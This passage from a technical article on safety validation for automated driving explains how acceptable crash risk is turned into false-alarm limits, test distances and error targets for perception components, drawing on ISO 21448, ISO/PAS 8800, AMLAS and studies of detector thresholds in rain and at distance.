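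Because deaths have their own limit, a system cannot make up for an extra death by preventing hundreds of bruises. But the rule does not distinguish between victims, so a car that hit fewer vehicles and more cyclists could still pass. ISO's 2019 text explicitly allows a higher risk from one hazard if lower risks from others compensate for it. A team that finds this trade-off unacceptable needs a separate criterion for cyclists.

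The comparison also has to use human driving in the same conditions. If designers restrict the function to safer roads, the human crash rate on those roads is lower too, and the criterion becomes stricter.

### How often may a car brake for nothing?

An annex to ISO's 2019 text contains a worked calculation for an emergency-braking system. The system operates between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g and may reduce the speed by at most 50 km/h. A false alarm counts as hazardous if it makes the car brake for longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to.

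Engineers first simulate two cars, one behind the other, travelling at the same speed. The car in front brakes for nothing. A program repeats this many times, each time drawing the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions, and counts how often they collide. The engineers then look up how many rear-end crashes already happen. If $N$ cars each travel $K$ kilometres a year and have $A$ rear-end crashes between them, the average distance between crashes is $NK/A$. The average distance between false alarms must then be at least

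$$D = C_a \cdot \frac{NK}{A} \cdot P$$

where $P$ is the share of false alarms that end in a collision and $C_a$ is a safety margin. ISO calculates $D$ separately for each speed limit, because both the crash rate and $P$ depend on speed.

Suppose that drivers have one rear-end crash in 2 million km and that the probability $P$ of a false alarm causing one is 5%. Without a safety margin, the distance $D$ allowed per false alarm is 2 million × 0.05, or 100,000 km. A car at this limit would have 20 false alarms in 2 million km, and on average one of them would cause a crash. If the simulation always includes a following car, but real cars have one close behind only half the time, $P$ falls to 2.5% and the limit rises to one false alarm in 50,000 km.

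This calculation does not account for the crashes that drivers would still cause. ISO's aim is that people with the system face no higher risk of a rear-end crash than people without it, but one extra crash in 2 million km would double the total unless the system prevented as many as it caused. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that emergency braking typically cannot prevent all the crashes that drivers cause, and suggests an extra factor to allow for this. If the system prevented 40% of them, it could cause at most one crash in 5 million km, and the limit would be one false alarm in 250,000 km.

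According to the same paper, the example in the 2022 edition is much stricter. It requires false alarms, whether or not they cause a crash, to be no more frequent than rear-end crashes by human drivers. With the figures above, that means at most one false alarm per 2 million km. The system would then have a positive risk balance if it prevented just over 5% of existing crashes.

To show that the car meets the limit, engineers can drive without a false alarm for a distance of

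$$\tau = -\ln(1-\alpha) \cdot D$$

where $\alpha$ is the confidence they want. At 95% confidence, $\tau$ is about three times $D$, which is 300,000 km for the first limit and 6 million km for the strict one. The formula assumes that false alarms happen at random and at a constant rate. If one occurs early in the test, ISO warns, the team may have to drive further than if it had simply started again from zero.

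Setting only an overall test distance can also hide conditions in which the car is dangerous. ISO's sample plan for collecting data includes 5% fog, which is 15,000 of the 300,000 km. If the car has no false alarms in that fog, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate in fog is below one per 5,000 km. A car with no false alarms in clear weather and one per 5,000 km in fog would exactly meet the overall limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* therefore recommends a separate validation target for each class of scenario, with its own coverage and confidence level.

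### Dividing the risk among hazards and components

When a driver is ready to intervene, the limits can be loose enough to test on the road. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. For a Level 3 car, the same kind of calculation gives test distances that are too long to drive. Engineers therefore divide the acceptable risk among the hazards, derive a limit for each component and test the components.

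Not every hazard on the list leads to a limit for a component. In their examples, which use simplified figures, Werling and colleagues treat three hazards differently:

| Hazard | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead | Accept the risk | Even with no reaction, it causes a severe injury only $6 \times 10^{-10}$ times an hour, or 0.4% of the human rate above |
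| The car changes lane when it should not | Remove automatic lane changes from the product | The sensors are unlikely to achieve the required failure rate |
| A stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane | Set a safety requirement | The car meets this situation every 50 hours and would crash each time if it did not react |

For the blocked lane, they allow one death in a billion hours. One in ten of these crashes would be fatal, so the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

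$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or once in 2 million encounters. Testing this directly would take about 2 million successful encounters. They propose instead that a camera, a radar and a lidar each check the lane independently, and that the car brakes if at least two of them detect the vehicle. If each sensor channel fails with probability $p$, two or more fail together with a probability of about $3p^2$. Each channel may then fail in one encounter out of about 2,450, which a team can test with several thousand encounters.

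But if thick fog blinds two of the sensors together in one encounter in a million, the risk from that alone is twice what is permitted. Road testing is also still needed after breaking the limit down. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* compares ways to reduce test driving and finds none that can fully replace it.

In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues set out the breakdown as a formal argument. They begin with a limit on crashes caused by the perception component and divide it among the hazards. For each hazard, they set limits on how often the situation occurs, how often the component makes a dangerous error sequence in it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. They then divide the limit on errors among conditions that affect only perception. They developed this method because earlier safety arguments didn't connect crash rates to the component's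 performance. For example, a template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument linking them.

### Who is responsible for the breakdown?

In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error limits for the AI component. They say that ISO 21448 calls for this breakdown at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. A supplier could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 and prove that its detector meets an error limit that nobody properly derived.

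There appears to be no direct published reply. One defence is that a component specification can reasonably leave vehicle-level risk to the vehicle standards, in which case the gap is in ISO 21448. Methods for the breakdown also exist outside the standards. Besides the one by Salay and colleagues, Patel and Jung mention proposals by Hofmeister and Kinalzyk (2023) and by Reisgys and colleagues (2025). In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine HAZOP with fault trees to derive limits for learned components, but argue against expecting a generic or fixed answer while the technology is changing so quickly.

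That is a good reason not to prescribe one method. A team should still show how it arrived at its numbers, and the standards could require this.

### Stop signs in 95% of frames

The traffic-sign component described by Hawkins shows what can go wrong between the limit for the car and the limit for the detector. The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on such a route gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. They then work out in how many frames the detector must find a sign before the car can rely on it, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably, even on a bad road. This leads to three safety requirements:

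- The component detects stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not give the figures that led to these limits, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough. In an invented example, the car is allowed to miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and passes 500 signs in that distance, so it is allowed to miss one sign in 500. At 50 km/h, it covers the last 80 metres before a sign in just under six seconds, which gives the detector about 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, at random, it will almost certainly find each sign in most of its frames.

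But errors can cluster by sign, as with the detector described earlier that always missed one vehicle in a hundred. A detector that always misses one stop sign in twenty can still score 95% if each sign appears in the same number of frames. The car would then drive past 25 stop signs in 1,000 miles instead of one. To rule this out, the requirement has to set a limit for signs as well as frames. For example, the detector could be required to find at least 499 out of 500 signs in ten frames before the car has to start braking. Testing this at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 different stop signs without a failure.

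The second requirement also depends heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate produces a false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the object database ignores isolated detections.

The developers then combine all three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Hawkins says they must justify this value by showing that it satisfies each of the original requirements. That may be difficult, because the score lets fewer false detections make up for more missed signs. The score also measures how well boxes overlap in the image, whereas the third requirement is in metres. The same error in the image means a larger error in metres when the sign is further away.

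### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

A detector can meet its target in one condition and miss it in another, such as fog. Patel and Jung developed a test for this problem. Their detector uses four neural networks to find cars in lidar scans, and it reports a car only if at least three of them find it. It measures its uncertainty about each detection by how much the networks disagree about the bounding box and by how low their confidence is that a car is there. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over all frames.

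A statistical procedure called Learn then Test chooses the threshold from recorded data. With a probability of at least 95%, the detector then meets the target, but only on data like the data used to choose the threshold. Patel and Jung therefore chose a threshold in one condition, kept it unchanged in another, and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The interval can lead to three outcomes:

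| Confidence interval | Outcome | What the engineers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the limit | The target is met in the new condition | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Entirely above the limit | The target is not met | Choose another threshold for this condition, restrict the function or add another safeguard |
| On both sides of the limit | Not determined | Treat the condition as unverified and record more data |

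They compared near with far distances and clear weather with rain, using the public datasets KITTI and nuScenes. They also transferred thresholds between the two datasets, each of which had its own trained detector. Before computing any results, they fixed three target limits (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%) and two looser limits for exploration (5% and 10%).

With every frame counted as an independent observation, the test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen at near distance or in clear weather often failed at far distance or in rain, while the reverse transfers always passed. At the 1% limit, the only transfer that failed in all five random divisions of the data was from nuScenes to KITTI, with the measure based on disagreement about the box. No transfer between clear weather and rain failed at 1%. None of the data was enough to choose a threshold for the two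 strictest limits.

The thresholds that passed at 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A frame counts as error-free under the target if the system accepts nothing in it, so a detector that rejected every car would pass with zero errors. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner.

A supplier who reported only AUROC, a common summary score, would have missed these failures. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one test, it rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections that the system accepted rose from 9% to 17%. The uncertainty flagged doubtful detections as well as before, but the detector made more wrong ones.

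### Why thousands of frames were not enough

Consecutive frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same objects from nearly the same position. If the detector mistakes a hedge for a car, it may repeat the error in 40 frames, which is closer to one observation than to 40. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis, counting each continuous recording as one observation. The test then reached a decision in only 5 of the 240 cases, all of them passes on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

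The bound that gave 299 wheelchair users for the pedestrian test set explains why. For any limit $\alpha$ on the error rate, the number $n$ of independent observations needed at 95% confidence is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This requires 29 observations without an error for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Any error raises the number required. Patel and Jung need these observations to choose a threshold, and a separate set to test it. They use a stricter error probability for the test, so at the 1% limit the second set needs at least 368 recordings, which brings the minimum for both sets to 667 for each condition.

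The study used 150 recordings from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI. Only 24 of the nuScenes recordings show rain in daylight, and splitting them into sets left 9 to 12 for each step, which is too few even for the 10% limit.

The shortfall is small in hours, since a nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds and 667 of them take less than four hours. But the recordings have to come from different streets and different rainy days, which a single four-hour drive would not provide. A company can calculate the minimum number of recordings before it sends out its test cars, and can deliberately include a larger share of rare conditions than ordinary driving would.

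The results by frame justify a closer look at rain and distance, but they do not prove that either causes the failures. A few unusual streets could have produced the result for rain, and the rainy recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic. The detector was also weak. On nuScenes, where the networks had only about half the usual training, it found fewer than 40% of the labelled cars, so the percentages are poor evidence of how a detector in a production car would perform. The bound on the number of recordings, however, applies to any detector.

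### Sending findings back to the hazard analysis

Developers also have to revise the limits on errors when they learn more about the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how requirements reach a learned component and how findings return to the engineers responsible for the whole system. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and applies to medical systems as well as cars.

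The work begins with the safety requirements for the whole system, including the criteria for acceptable risk. Engineers then state what the component has to do, without mentioning machine learning. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. If a second sensor or a human supervisor can catch some errors, this requirement can be less strict. The engineers then translate the requirement into measurable limits on the model's errors, such as a maximum error of five pixels in locating a feature, and specify the conditions in which the limits apply, such as the range of lighting.

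Next, the team checks whether these limits are strict enough. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and see whether it behaves safely. The simulated errors need to be realistic. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, and the car compensates by using the majority result from several frames. If the errors are independent, the majority result from 15 frames misses a pedestrian only 0.4% of the time, but using the majority doesn't help with pedestrians the detector always misses.

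AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, so it depends on the same earlier breakdown as ISO/PAS 8800. However, it also requires the team to analyse the model's outputs in detail and report any new kind of failure to the engineers who assess the whole system. Those engineers may then change the risk rating of a hazard. If the model shows dangerous behaviour that nobody could have foreseen at system level, the team must write a new requirement to prevent it.

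Tests might show, for instance, that a detector reports a stop sign whenever a lorry with a red octagonal logo is ahead. In the original analysis, the engineers may have assumed that false detections of stop signs would be brief and rare. But a car following this lorry on a motorway could brake repeatedly, so they would have to assess a hazardous event that was not on their list.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers likewise report requirements that the AI system cannot meet, and the engineers responsible for the vehicle may then change those requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons why a requirement cannot be met: developers cannot find suitable data, the model does not generalize to new conditions, or the evidence is too weak.

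Their own case is a learned program that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A wrong estimate could cause overcharging and, in the worst case, make the battery overheat uncontrollably. A simple conventional monitor therefore checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can build and test this monitor with ordinary methods, so it can take over the strictest requirement. But as Skoglund and colleagues point out, the learned component remains partly responsible for safety unless the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure. A map of known stop signs could back up a sign detector in the same way, but it would not help with a temporary sign at roadworks, where the detector would still have to meet the original limit.
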